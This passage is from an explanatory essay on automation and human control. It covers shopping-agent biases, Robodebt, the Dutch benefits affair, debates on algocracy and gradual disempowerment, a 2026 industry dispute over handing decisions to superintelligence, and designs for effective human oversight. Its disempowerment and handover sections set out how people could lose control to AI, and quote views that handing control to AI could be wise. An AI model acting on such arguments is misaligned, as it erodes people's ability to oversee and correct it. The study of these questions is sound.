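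An instruction to prioritise price countered the badge much better, but it also made the agent more than three times as sensitive to price and cut the weight it gave to customer ratings by about three quarters. A buyer who wanted a good chair at a fair price could end up with a cheap, bad one.

Agents can also settle too early when they ask sellers for offers. *Magentic Marketplace* (2025) tested this in a simulated market where AI agents dealt with businesses for customers. All the models strongly favoured the first proposal they received. In some conditions, GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose it every time. In the mildest case, GPT-4.1 chose the first proposal 60% of the time and the third 13.3% of the time. Position in search results mattered much less. If many customers used such agents, businesses could gain more sales from faster replies than from better quality or lower prices.

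### Who controls the purchase

The buyer instructs the agent, but its developer decides how it interprets those instructions, and a shop can influence the agent's choice through badges and layout. In the "Overall Pick" experiment, a shop could have changed that choice far more by giving a product the badge than by moving it to the top row. A developer could also favour sellers that pay it a commission, and the buyer might not notice, though neither experiment tested this prediction.

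The biases are well established for the models and conditions in these experiments. Newer models may behave differently, and even within the first study the estimated advantage of the top row nearly doubled between August and September 2025. It is less certain that real buyers end up with worse products, because people also favour products that appear at the top of the page or carry badges. An agent could still do better than a tired person who looks at three chairs and buys one. But millions of people using the same model might all make the same mistake, whereas individual shoppers have different habits.

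Agents could also give customers more bargaining power. Comparing 50 phone contracts takes a person hours, so many people stay with a company that treats them badly. An agent that compared the contracts in minutes would make it easier to leave. For expensive purchases, a buyer could ask the agent to show several options and explain why it rejected the rest before it pays. Reviewing the options would use some of the time the agent saved, but the buyer would still make the choice.

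## How publics lose notice, appeal and influence

A customer who dislikes a company's chatbot can often go to a rival, but someone who claims a government benefit cannot go elsewhere. The law therefore usually requires an agency to tell the person, give reasons and hear any objection before it stops a payment. Citizens also have some say, through elections and public debate, in the rules the agency applies. Automation can weaken all of these protections.

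### Notice, reasons and a hearing

American lawyers call the individual protections, such as notice and appeal, due process. Danielle Citron's *Technological Due Process* (2008) describes how they can fail when a program makes the decision. If a letter doesn't explain why a program stopped someone's benefits, that person has nothing to argue against. Benefits systems in Colorado and Texas kept no record of the facts and rules behind each step, so nobody could properly review a decision. Programs also wrongly identified some parents as owing child support, and those parents lost in court by default because they got no notice of the claim.

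People who get a hearing may face an official who assumes that the computer is right. An expert could examine the program, but American courts decide how much procedure the government owes someone by weighing the benefit against the cost. Citron argued that this test works badly for software. If an expert would charge $50,000 to find a fault that cost one claimant $2,000, a court considering that claimant alone would probably not require the examination. But if the same fault affected 1,000 claimants, it cost them $2 million in total, far more than the expert's fee.

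Officials lose discretion too. Agencies may avoid policies that call for judgement, because these are harder to program. According to a legal aid worker whom Citron cites, IT specialists in Massachusetts talked officials out of benefits policies that would have been difficult and expensive to automate. Automation may also leave fewer officials to exercise judgement. Florida cut the workforce of its department for children and families by 43% after automating its benefits system.

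Programmers can change a rule without meaning to. Suppose the law stops benefits for anyone who leaves a job "without good cause", and the program gives caseworkers a menu of five good causes. A claimant whose good cause isn't on the menu loses her benefits, although no legislator voted for that list. An American agency that wanted to make such a rule openly would normally have to publish a draft and invite comments. Citron accepts that automation saves money, applies rules the same way in every case and spares people a trip to an office. She objects that agencies gained these advantages without replacing the safeguards lost to automation.

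### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme used tax records to claim back welfare payments from people, many of whom owed nothing. A public inquiry led by the former judge Catherine Holmes published its report, *Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*, in July 2023. According to the report, the scheme began in 2015 as a budget measure and looked for overpayments as far back as the 2010–11 financial year.

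People on benefits reported their earnings every fortnight, and the law based each payment on what they had earned in that fortnight. The tax office had only annual figures. Under a method called income averaging, the program spread a person's annual earnings evenly over the year and treated the result as their actual fortnightly income.

The table shows what this could do to a casual worker who worked in 13 of the year's 26 fortnights and claimed benefits in the other 13. The example is invented and uses simplified rates. The full benefit is A$500 a fortnight, and she loses 50 cents of it for every dollar she earns above A$100.

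| Per fortnight | 13 fortnights without work | 13 fortnights with work |
|---|---|---|
| Actual earnings | A$0 | A$2,000 |
| Benefit she was due and received | A$500 | A$0 |
| Earnings after averaging | A$1,000 | A$1,000 |
| Benefit due after averaging | A$50 | A$50 |

The program would calculate that she had received A$450 too much in each of the 13 fortnights when she claimed, and would bill her for A$5,850. Averaging is accurate only if earnings are steady. Peter Whiteford, who examined the method for the Commission, wrote on Austaxpolicy, a tax policy site, that steady earnings were unlikely for people without standard full-time hours. Students were especially exposed because the tax year and the academic year do not coincide.

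Before Robodebt, a mismatch between tax records and the income a welfare recipient had reported was a reason for an official to investigate. Staff contacted the recipient and, if necessary, the employer to find out what the person had earned each fortnight before calculating a debt. Robodebt replaced that check with a letter asking recipients to confirm or correct their income online. If they did not respond or could not supply the details, the program averaged the income in their tax records across fortnights. The department had handled about 20,000 cases a year by hand, and the new system started about that many a week at its peak.

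Robodebt moved the burden of proof, and the work of gathering evidence, onto recipients. Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* explains that recipients had to disprove a debt, often with payslips and bank statements going back several years. The department could have compelled employers and banks to produce these records, but a former café worker whose employer had since closed had no such power.

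Appeals helped only the people who made them. From 2017, members of the tribunal that hears welfare appeals ruled in individual cases that averaged income alone could not prove a debt. The department did not challenge these rulings, but it kept averaging other people's incomes. The tribunal did not publish the rulings, so most recipients could not know that someone with the same complaint had won.

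Ministers and the public also lacked information they needed to object. LSJ, an Australian legal magazine, reports that one government department repeatedly warned another in early 2015 that the scheme might need new legislation. The proposal that reached cabinet, which the Commission found misleading, did not disclose the plan to use averaging. Because there was no bill, Parliament never voted on the method. Citron had worried about programmers changing rules by accident, but here officials chose a method that the law did not allow.

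Robodebt raised A$1.73 billion in unlawful debts against more than 400,000 people, according to Mortgage Business. The New Daily (2023) reports that the government collected more than A$750 million of this from 381,000 people. The scheme faced heavy public criticism by the end of 2016, but the government kept raising debts based solely on income averaging until November 2019, according to APRA's *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024). The Royal Commission called the scheme "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal", as quoted in the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*.

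The first Robodebt settlement, in 2020, was worth A$1.2 billion, mostly in refunds and cancelled debts. In 2025 the government agreed to pay a further A$475 million in compensation. SBS News' *Robodebt victims share in millions as Australia's largest-ever class action settlement approved* (2026) reports that the court approved the 2025 agreement in June 2026 and that the total cost to the government is more than A$2.4 billion, well above the debts it had tried to collect.

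About 125,000 people are due compensation, according to AAP News' *Compensation payouts to robodebt victims to be tax free*. Split equally, A$475 million would be A$3,800 each before any deductions. Parliament passed a bill on the treatment of these payments in September (OPAX, *Knox Class Action (Facilitation) Bill 2026*, 2026). The lawsuit's funder has appealed over its own payout (Caulfield, *Robodebt class action funder goes to appeals court over payout*, 2026).

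Robodebt involved no AI, and an official averaging incomes with a calculator would have produced the same false debts. Automation made it possible to produce hundreds of thousands of them by removing the staff investigations that would have exposed the error. The department could instead have used the same tax records to choose which cases its staff should investigate.

### The Dutch childcare benefits affair

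The Dutch tax authority wrongly accused tens of thousands of parents of childcare benefit fraud, and the government resigned over the affair in January 2021. Unlike Robodebt, the affair involved discrimination by nationality. A program scored applications for the risk of error or fraud, and one of its indicators was whether the applicant was a Dutch citizen. Officials reviewed the highest-scoring applications, but Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) reports that nobody told them, or could tell them, why an application had scored highly.

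The law was also much harsher. Parents who could not account for a small part of their childcare costs could have to repay the whole year's benefit, sometimes tens of thousands of euros. The country's highest administrative court upheld this reading of the law for years and reversed its position only in 2019. Parents had human reviewers, reasons of a sort and a right of appeal, but none of these helped much while the courts accepted the rule.

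### Whether people should have a right to a human decision

Human officials can also be arbitrary. In *Refugee Roulette* (2007), Jaya Ramji-Nogales, Andrew Schoenholtz and Philip Schrag compared how American judges decided asylum cases. At the immigration court in Miami, Colombian applicants had an 88% chance of success with one judge and 5% with another. Differences between cases could hardly explain a gap that large. Each judge could give reasons, but an unsuccessful applicant could not have learned from them that a different judge would probably have said yes.

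A program would at least give the same answer to the same facts. It also can't dislike an applicant's accent, although it can reproduce prejudice in the data or rules that people give it. Consistency is less valuable if the rule is bad. Robodebt applied the same method to everyone's annual income, which did little harm to people with steady pay but a great deal to casual workers.

In *A Right to a Human Decision* (2020), the law professor Aziz Huq doubts that people should have a general right to a human decision. Huq finds that neither accuracy, participation, reasons nor dignity justifies such a right. People make mistakes, and they often cannot explain their own thinking accurately. Huq suggests a right to a "well-calibrated machine decision" instead, which would direct attention to how well a system performs. Green's survey of oversight policies gives this view some support, since governments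 often required a human reviewer without evidence that reviewers help.

Robodebt would have failed Huq's standard, because testing it on a few hundred people with known fortnightly earnings would have exposed the false debts. But someone has to run that test and have the power to act on it, and the officials who knew most about averaging had concealed it from cabinet. A right to a good machine decision is therefore hard to use without notice, reasons and somewhere to complain, though a human need not make the original decision.

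### Decisions that nobody can follow or share

In *The Threat of Algocracy* (2016), the philosopher John Danaher argues that public decisions are legitimate only if people can take some part in them and understand how they are made. He uses "algocracy" for government in which algorithms shape and constrain those decisions. He argues that as governments rely on algorithms whose reasoning is beyond human understanding, their decisions lose legitimacy even when the results are good.

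Danaher adapts an objection to rule by experts from the philosopher David Estlund, who put it as "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" He considers several remedies, such as human review and giving people their own software to keep up, but doubts that any is enough.

Someone who judges governments purely by results will reject Danaher's starting point. Most citizens also cannot follow how a central bank sets interest rates, but journalists and opposition politicians can question its governor, and other economists can judge the answers. Danaher's worry applies fully only where no person could question and judge decisions in this way. It does not apply to Robodebt, because anyone could understand its method once they knew about it. Danaher treats secrecy as a separate problem, and it is easier to fix.

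Kiel Brennan-Marquez and Stephen Henderson make a different objection in *Artificial Intelligence and Role-Reversible Judgment* (2019). They argue that in a democracy, people who judge others should be liable to be judged in the same way. A juror who convicts a defendant could one day be on trial before a jury. That gives jurors a reason to take care and expresses the idea that citizens judge one another as equals. A machine can never stand trial, so on this view it should not decide guilt even if it makes fewer mistakes than a jury.

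Their argument is strongest for criminal trials. A well-paid official who decides benefit claims is unlikely to need benefits, so the reversal of roles is mostly theoretical. But officials and legislators live under the same laws as everyone else. In *Who Can Say No?*, McKee (2026) applies a similar idea to AI companies. McKee argues that someone controls a system only if they can detect a problem, challenge it, stop the system and reverse its effects, and have "something to lose" by failing to act.

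### Gradual disempowerment

McKee also argues that control is "given away, one delegation at a time". *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) explains how this could happen to a whole society without any AI system trying to seize power. It argues that governments, markets and cultures serve people partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because these institutions cannot run without them. If machines did the work instead, institutions would have less reason to respond to what people want.

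A government needs citizens to staff its offices, pay its taxes and fight its wars. Soldiers drawn from the population may refuse to fire on it, and a strike can shut down the country. According to *Gradual Disempowerment*, AI could weaken these constraints on government. Tax revenue would come mainly from AI companies, software would replace officials, and automated surveillance and weapons would let a government suppress protests without relying on soldiers. Citizens could still vote, but politicians would rely on AI for advice on what laws to pass and even for explanations of existing law.

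Kulveit and his co-authors expect that such a country could have less crime, less petty corruption and better public services, at least at first. In their most extreme scenario, though, people lose the power to secure even basic necessities. Some steps in the argument have much more support than others.

| Step | Support |
|---|---|
| States extended education and political rights partly because they needed workers, taxpayers and soldiers | Historical research, although other causes also mattered |
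| States that live on oil revenue listen to citizens less | Comparisons between countries, with conflicting results |
| AI will do most of the work that now pays for the state | Conjecture; total employment has changed little so far |
| Governments will then become less responsive, even if elections continue | Conjecture, by analogy with oil states |
| Automated security forces will make protest ineffective | Conjecture; surveillance tools exist, but people still staff the forces |
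| People will fail to stop the process | Conjecture, and the most disputed step |

Political scientists call countries that live mainly on income such as oil revenue "rentier states". In Saudi Arabia and Oman, many citizens live fairly well but have little political power. These two countries illustrate the first thing Kulveit and his co-authors fear, a state that provides for people without having to listen to them. *Position* (2026), a proposal to tax AI use before governments lose the incentive to do so, describes most citizens of Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman as living in abject poverty, which is wrong about the latter two.

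But oil may not be the cause. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo, in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011), followed countries over many decades and found no general tendency for oil to make them less democratic. Norway was a democracy before it found oil and still is one. Pensioners pay relatively little tax on earnings and do not serve in the army, yet governments are careful not to offend them, which suggests that votes have some force of their own. Neither example is conclusive, because Norway still taxes its workers and pensioners live in countries that depend on other people's work.

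Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects to the last step. In gradual scenarios, each loss of influence makes the next more likely, and nothing counteracts this. Jedlička argues that this leaves out conflict and people's ability to organise, and expects that the prospect of very powerful AI could cause major upheaval before the technology arrives. The Teamsters' lawsuit over driverless lorries and California's law on reaching a human agent are small examples of resistance. Kulveit and his co-authors had already argued that companies could use their growing wealth to influence both laws and public opinion, which would make such resistance harder.

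Other critics question whether handing over decisions would be bad. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* points out that people are often selfish and incompetent, and suggests that if AI systems reliably did what people intended, it could be "a grave mistake not to hand over control". Another proposal is to give everyone a personal AI that represents their interests. *Individual AI representatives don’t solve Gradual Disempowerement* replies that this would help only a little, because states and corporations pursue their own goals and could use AI too, probably with far more computing power than an ordinary household can afford.

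### The dispute of November 2026

In late 2026 leading AI companies argued publicly about whether people should hand decisions to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than humans. In October Dean Ball, an executive at OpenAI, told an audience at Harvard that the industry had a "silent consensus" that machines would replace people as the driving force in society. He said people shared this view because they thought the outcome was inevitable rather than good (The Harvard Crimson, *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans*, 2026). Ball published a version of the lecture, *The Silent Consensus* (2026), on 18 November.

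A week earlier, *Handing over humanity* (Teslo, 2026) quoted someone who builds AI at a large company. This person did not want humanity to lose power permanently, but said of the time after superintelligence, "I cannot see any other option for where humanity will go." One anonymous remark does not show how common this view is.

On 25 November, Mills (2026), in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, reported that some employees of Anthropic, the company behind the AI model Claude, thought humanity would, and often should, hand authority to superintelligent systems. The argument was that if AI can prevent disasters or cure diseases better than people, people will die if it isn't allowed to decide. Mills also quoted a February interview in which Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said of "life-critical, safety-critical cases" that "we really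 want to turn it over" to AI. Amodei had also said there would be many cases where people should stay in charge even if they made worse decisions.

Rivals disagreed without naming Anthropic. Meta's AI chief, Alexandr Wang, wrote, "We should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI." OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said, "I want people to have the agency over the future." An Anthropic spokesperson replied that Amodei had often argued for human control and that the company trains Claude not to undermine human oversight.

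Amodei replied the same day that it was "absurd" to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will. He wrote that AI should remain subject to "legitimate democratic processes", as quoted by Castro (2026) in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*. He compared the question to old arguments about autocracy, under which a ruler might decide faster but people would lose the right to govern themselves. This is close to Danaher's view that good results are not enough.

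He also distinguished governing from completing a task. He wrote that handing governance to AI is "a terrible idea", according to *Amodei says he does not want to 'surrender human free will'* (Constantin, 2026). But he had a mixed view of letting AI drive a car, design a cancer drug or write software from start to finish. He thought some uses might have to slow or stop, for example where people needed time to adjust to losing their jobs.

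Amodei accused unnamed rivals of "vibes-based commercial and political positioning". *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will* (Mills, 2026) quotes his complaint that they repeated slogans about human control "without actually doing anything different in their products". Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, agreed with him on this. Axios stood by its report. Altman had called a gradual handover a "terrible idea" that month, the same words Amodei used.

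Altman, his colleague Greg Brockman and OpenAI then published *People must remain in control of the future* on 30 November. Beyond the general claim in its title, it calls for limits on "how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people".

Critics of both companies were not reassured. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Being Against Handoverism*, found Amodei's reply consistent with his earlier public statements, but argued that no AI company has a stable plan for keeping people in charge of superintelligence. Mowshowitz thinks the only workable alternative is not to build superintelligence. Williams (2026), in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, argued that readers could reasonably infer from Amodei's writing that he supported a handover, and that other leaders at Anthropic had been more explicit.

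Amodei's distinction between governing and completing tasks is hard to apply to public administration, where completing a task can also be an act of governing. A program can calculate a welfare debt from start to finish, but the calculation also determines how the state treats a citizen. In Australia, an automated system calculated these debts under a rule that Parliament had never approved. A government could automate thousands of such tasks, each for a sensible reason, without deciding to hand governance to a machine.

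## What keeps people effective alongside machines

Two employers can install the same machine and leave their workers with very different jobs. Researchers first documented this after the Second World War in British coal mines, where teams used the same equipment in two different ways.

### Two ways to work the same coal face

Before longwall mining, small groups of miners organised themselves and did every job at a short stretch of coal. The longwall method used a machine to cut a much longer face and a conveyor to carry the coal away, and managers gave each task to a different group. In *Some Social and Psychological Consequences of the Longwall Method of Coal-Getting*, Trist and Bamforth (1951) described how this broke up the self-organising groups on which safety and output had depended. They argued that employers should design the technology and the organisation of work together, an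 approach researchers now call sociotechnical.

Each group of workers on a conventional longwall was paid differently. Cuttermen were paid by the yard cut, so they did not mind leaving some coal for the next group to dig out. Fillers were paid by the ton loaded, and put in roof supports without worrying much about the pullers, who later had to remove them. The pullers left the old supports lying in the cutting track. Trist and his colleagues observed that every group worked as though the cycle "were limited to their own task".

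Some pits used the same machinery but organised the work differently. Trist, Higgin and colleagues called this "composite" working, because a common task and a single shared pay note reunited the men who worked the whole cycle. The men could do several jobs and decided among themselves who did which. The researchers compared a conventional face with a composite one that had similar conditions and the same technology, and published the research in full in 1963.

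| | Conventional | Composite |
|---|---|---|
| Output, as a share of the face's estimated potential | 78% | 95% |
| Absence, as a share of possible shifts | 20.0% | 8.2% |

Relative to what each face could produce, the composite team's output was about 22% higher, and its members missed fewer than half as many shifts. The comparison covers two faces, and the men were not randomly assigned to them. The composite team was also paid differently, so the figures can't separate the effect of shared work from that of shared pay. But the comparison does show that the machinery had not determined the miners' position, since the composite team kept much of the variety and discretion in their work, while the men on the other face lost most of it.

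Miners' groups kept some of their autonomy through several changes in pay and equipment, but lost it when full automation arrived with surveillance that let managers monitor the work in detail.

### Practising without the machine

Someone who must take over from a machine needs recent practice. In 2013 the US Federal Aviation Administration urged airlines to let pilots fly by hand when conditions were suitable, but it set no minimum number of hours. Flying by hand adds to a crew's workload, so airlines have reason to avoid it in busy airspace. Casner's simulator tests suggest that practice should include navigating without a map display and recognising a failed instrument, because pilots had more trouble with these than with handling the controls.

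Simulators let people rehearse failures that would be too dangerous to create in real life. According to Crootof and colleagues, Boeing began recommending simulator training for the 737 MAX after pilots in simulator tests used the wrong procedures for emergencies involving its hidden software. Airlines must pay for the simulators and take crews off normal duty for training. Simulators are also limited by what their designers know, so airlines could not have rehearsed a fault in the software before they knew it existed.

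Mitchell and colleagues want people who oversee AI agents to do the underlying work without AI regularly, or to rotate between assisted and unassisted versions of it. A claims handler who settles 40 claims a day with software and 20 without it would, by working one day in ten unassisted, settle 380 claims in ten days instead of 400, or 5% fewer. That is a small loss if it preserves the handler's judgement, but nobody has established how much practice is enough. The Polish doctors already alternated between days with AI and days without, so if AI caused the fall in their detection rate, rotation alone did not prevent it.

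### Deciding before seeing the machine's answer

A reviewer can also form a judgement before the machine shows its own. Researchers call this a cognitive forcing function, a step that makes people think before they can accept an answer. In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos tested three versions with 199 people. One made people decide first, another made them wait for the AI's suggestion, and the third showed it only on request. In the combined results, people using these designs followed wrong suggestions less often than when they were simply given the AI's explanations.

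Participants gave the worst ratings to the designs that most reduced over-reliance, so software companies may hesitate to include them. The designs also helped most among people who enjoy effortful thinking, who may need them least. Deciding first also takes time, and a reviewer with 72 seconds per claim would have little chance to reach a considered view.

Mitchell and colleagues suggest some lighter forms of friction for AI agents. A program could display the question "What evidence would change your mind?" before an important approval, or show several options instead of one recommendation. They have not tested these measures. A user who sees the same question 20 times a day might soon start typing any answer just to dismiss it.

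People can trust a machine too little as well as too much, so adding friction does not always improve their decisions. In 1983 Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet officer, doubted a computer's report of an American missile attack and was right. But the captain of the USS *John S. McCain*, an American destroyer, distrusted the ship's fault-prone navigation system and often ran it in backup manual mode. Crootof and colleagues report that this mode switched off built-in safeguards, which contributed to the ship's collision in 2017. A useful remedy has to help people tell good output from bad, which general scepticism does not do.

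### Using attention where it matters

Someone who has to approve every step of an AI agent's work will probably stop reading the requests. Mitchell and colleagues propose listing in advance what an agent may do alone, automating checks that need no human judgement, and grouping related actions into one review. An agent repairing a website could then edit test files without approval, show all its changes together, and ask separately before deleting a database.

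This saves attention, but it depends on someone predicting which actions are dangerous. A harmless-looking edit to a settings file might expose customers' data. Grouping also means the user sees a mistake only after the agent has built on it. Mitchell and her co-authors therefore want several measures used at once, including some that work even when the overseer is tired, such as breaks, shifts and later audits.

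Adaptive automation is another way to keep people attentive. The system does more or less depending on the situation or the operator's performance, and sometimes returns a task to the operator. Raja Parasuraman, Mustapha Mouloua and Robert Molloy tested this in 1996 with a simulated flying task. Some participants took over an automated monitoring task for ten minutes midway through a session. Afterwards they noticed more of the automation's failures than participants whose monitoring task had stayed automated throughout.

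Returning a task to a person is worthwhile only if the benefit outweighs the risk of the handover. If the person is already busy, the handover could cause the error it was meant to prevent, and drivers need several seconds to understand a road they have not been watching. Planned handovers during quiet periods are safer. The experiment was a laboratory simulation, so it does not show how long the benefit would last in a control room.

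Designers can also change the interface that overseers use. *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (Faas, Dargasz and colleagues, 2026) followed eight tutors on a German university statistics course for three months. Each week, every tutor read at least five conversations between students and an AI learning assistant and commented on how the assistant should have behaved. The tutors found the work repetitive and could not tell whether their comments had any effect. In the ninth week, the researchers introduced six changes.

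| Change | Tutors' response |
|---|---|
| A filter for choosing which conversations to review | Valued the control and found the work more stimulating |
| A page for sharing conversations with other tutors | Felt more of a sense of community |
| An inbox with feedback on their comments | Found it useful but wanted it more often |
| A revision of the assistant based on their comments | Understood the purpose better but wanted continuous updates |
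| A way to save conversations for later | Said little about it; one tutor used it to get advice from colleagues |
| Messages to individual students | Said little about it; some used it to correct particular mistakes |

Afterwards, seven of the eight tutors rated their sense of mastery higher than before, and the eighth rated it the same. But the tutors still did not know whether most of their comments mattered, because the team had revised the assistant only once. They also contradicted one another, and one tutor noticed that they had judged the same behaviour to be a problem in one conversation and good in another. An interface can show such disagreements, but Faas and colleagues point out that someone responsible for the assistant has to decide what it should do.

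The tutors used the new interface for only about three weeks, and all six changes were introduced at the same time. The study recorded how the work felt to the tutors, so it can't show whether they caught more of the assistant's mistakes. It is better evidence about why overseers lose interest. More interesting work may help overseers stay attentive, but the researchers would have to count missed errors to find out.

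### Giving reviewers real authority

Alert and skilled reviewers also need to be free to overrule the system. An employer can provide a button that stops it, but staff will hesitate to press the button if they have to answer for every delay. Crootof and colleagues describe American doctors who consult NarxCare, an algorithm that scores patients' risk of misusing opioids. Its maker insists that the score does not replace a doctor's diagnosis. But a doctor who overrules a high score risks prosecution for overprescribing, even though researchers worry that the score wrongly flags cancer patients.

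Protected disagreement would mean that nobody punishes a reviewer for a good-faith override, even one that turns out to be wrong. Mitchell and colleagues add that reviewers should not have output targets that discourage scrutiny, or benefit personally from approving the result. Protection also has a drawback, because judges who overrode recommendations to release defendants sometimes made outcomes worse. An organisation can manage this by examining overrides for patterns, such as harsher treatment of one group, without punishing individual mistakes.

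Limiting the number of cases per reviewer gives reviewers the time they need to use their authority. In the example of the 400 daily claims, spending 12 minutes on each would take ten reviewers instead of one. The extra salaries may cancel out the money an office hoped to save by installing the software.

Audits can reveal whether reviewers are really checking what they approve. A manager can see whether reviews take longer when cases are harder, or plant known errors among the real cases and count how many the reviewer catches. Airports similarly insert images of weapons into X-rays of real luggage. Planted errors can be used to estimate the share of mistakes that get through, which the override rate doesn't show. But small tests are imprecise. If a reviewer catches 2 of 20 planted errors, the estimated detection rate is 10%, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 1% to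 32%.

These audits are also workplace surveillance, as Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge. An employer could use the data to discipline people, and reviewers who know they are being timed could leave files open without reading them. Tests work better as a check on workload and design. If most reviewers miss the same planted error, the employer probably needs to change the screen or the target before it blames the staff.

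### Bargaining over automation

Employers can withdraw most of these protections when they become expensive. Workers are in a stronger position if the employer needs their agreement.

The clearest recent example in the United States is the contract for dockworkers on the East and Gulf coasts. Their union, the International Longshoremen's Association, struck for three days in October 2024, mainly over pay and automation, and its members approved the six-year contract in February 2025. The contract raises wages by about 62% over its term and bars fully automated terminals and equipment that works without human involvement. Employers can introduce partly automated equipment only after agreeing with the union on staffing and on protection for the existing workforce.

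The contract gives dockworkers a say before a machine arrives, when employers can still change its design and staffing. If a barred machine would have moved containers more cheaply, importers and their customers pay the difference, and the port may lose business to rivals that automate. The contract protects jobs more directly than skill or discretion, because a dockworker can keep a job beside a crane and still have little to decide.

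Few workers can copy this deal. Dockworkers could close ports from Maine to Texas, but call-centre employees have much less power to interrupt trade. Only about one American worker in ten belongs to a union. The dockworkers' contract expires in 2030, when employers may have better machines and stronger reasons to refuse similar terms.

Consultation rights depend less on the threat of a strike. German employers need the agreement of the works council, which employees elect, before they introduce technology that can monitor staff behaviour or performance. Since 2021, a council that has to assess an AI system can also call in an expert at the employer's expense. This gives employees information as well as a veto, but the veto covers monitoring, not every decision to automate. The process takes employers time as well as money.

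### Justifying an algorithm before using it

People who deal with a government agency usually have no union to bargain for them. Green proposes a two-stage process for agencies that want to use an algorithm for important decisions, starting with a published case for using it. The agency would have to rule out uses that would be unjust no matter how accurate the algorithm was, and Green thinks police facial recognition is one of these. It would then have to consider how much discretion the decision needs and how far tests support trusting the algorithm.

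| | Decision needs little discretion | Decision needs much discretion |
|---|---|---|
| **Less trustworthy algorithm** | People decide, with the algorithm's help only if rigorous research shows a benefit | People decide alone |
| **More trustworthy algorithm** | The algorithm decides mostly or entirely | People decide, with the algorithm's help only if rigorous research shows a benefit |

Calculating a welfare debt needs fairly little discretion, but Robodebt's averaging was unreliable. Green's table would therefore have left those decisions mainly to people.

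If people are to work with the algorithm, the agency must also show that the combination works. It would first test the system on members of the public in a laboratory, which is quick and cheap, and then test it on the staff who would use it. After adoption, it would keep recording how staff respond.

In the second stage, the public or an elected body approves or rejects the plan. Since 2018, city departments in Cambridge, Massachusetts, have had to report on a surveillance system's purpose and effects, discuss it at a public meeting and get the city council's approval. American federal agencies could adapt the procedure they use for new regulations, in which they publish a draft and respond to public comments.

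Green's proposal would shift responsibility to the people who choose the system. After Detroit police wrongly arrested a Black man because of a false facial recognition match, the companies behind the system and the police chief all blamed poor work by investigators. The chief had said that the system would misidentify people about 96% of the time. Under Green's process, police leaders would have had to defend that record in public before anyone used the system.

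Green has stronger evidence that existing policies fail than that this one would work. In 2022 Green found no policy that required agencies to test people and algorithms together before deployment. The process would also take time. If officials currently make more mistakes than a new program would, people will suffer from those mistakes while the agency prepares its case. An agency could write a misleading report, as Australian officials misled their cabinet over Robodebt. Publishing the report would at least let tribunals, journalists and welfare lawyers check the method.

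### Regulating the whole system

Engineers cannot use public approval to decide design details such as where to put a warning light. Crootof and colleagues want regulators to set rules for the machine, the operator and the organisation together, as American agencies already do in three industries.

Railway rules are the most detailed. Designers of systems that automatically stop trains must account for the operator's limited memory and ability to take in information. The systems must give timely warnings, explain what the automation has done and why, and keep the operator actively involved for at least 30 minutes at a time. A display can use no more than seven colours. Companies must also record their assumptions about human performance so they can later compare them with what operators do.

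Nuclear regulation relies more on guidance. After Three Mile Island, certain applicants for permission to build a reactor had to submit a control-room design that reflected current research on how people work with equipment. The regulator's guidelines on displays, alarms and workstations are 563 pages long. Makers of some medical devices must test whether the intended users can operate them effectively. The guidance for these devices is more general, because a nurse may use one in a noisy ward, a dark room or a moving ambulance.

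Crootof and colleagues call these regimes successful but do not measure how many accidents the rules have prevented. The rules do address known problems, including missing instruments, as at Three Mile Island. They are also expensive to write, follow and enforce, which is easier to justify for a reactor than for a program that sorts job applications. Crootof and colleagues therefore accept that audits, risk assessments and rights to challenge a decision may sometimes work better than adding a person.

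Such rules are also easier to enforce when their aim is clear. Inspectors can count train crashes, but testing whether a reviewer protects "fairness" is much harder when people disagree about what it means. Responsibility can also go unassigned when one organisation makes a system and another uses it. Crootof and her co-authors criticised the 2021 draft of the EU's AI Act because it asked companies that use a system to do little more than follow the maker's instructions on oversight. The final Act requires those companies to provide competent overseers, but it still divides responsibility for the system between its maker and its user.

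### When no person can help in time

Some failures happen too fast for any of these remedies. Gaube and colleagues acknowledge that oversight may sometimes be humanly impossible. A driver with one second's warning can't benefit from better training the way a nuclear operator with ten minutes can. Automatic emergency braking is a better response in the driver's case, and pilots of some aircraft can't override certain commands that keep the plane within safe limits.

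Crootof and colleagues recommend that designers give machines a safe way to fail, such as stopping or returning to base, for emergencies in which a person could not react fast enough. They also recommend a recorder like an aircraft's black box, so that investigators can find out what went wrong. People then do their work outside the emergency. Beforehand, engineers test the system and set its limits, and managers decide where it may operate. Afterward, investigators use the records to correct the system.

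Full automation is risky too, as the Boeing 737 MAX showed when its software acted on data from one faulty sensor. A fast automatic response therefore needs independent sensors and thorough testing, both of which cost money. It also needs a safe state to return to, which a driverless taxi usually has but an aircraft in flight does not. If a person would be too slow and the machine has no such state, the operator can only restrict what the machine does or keep it out of service.
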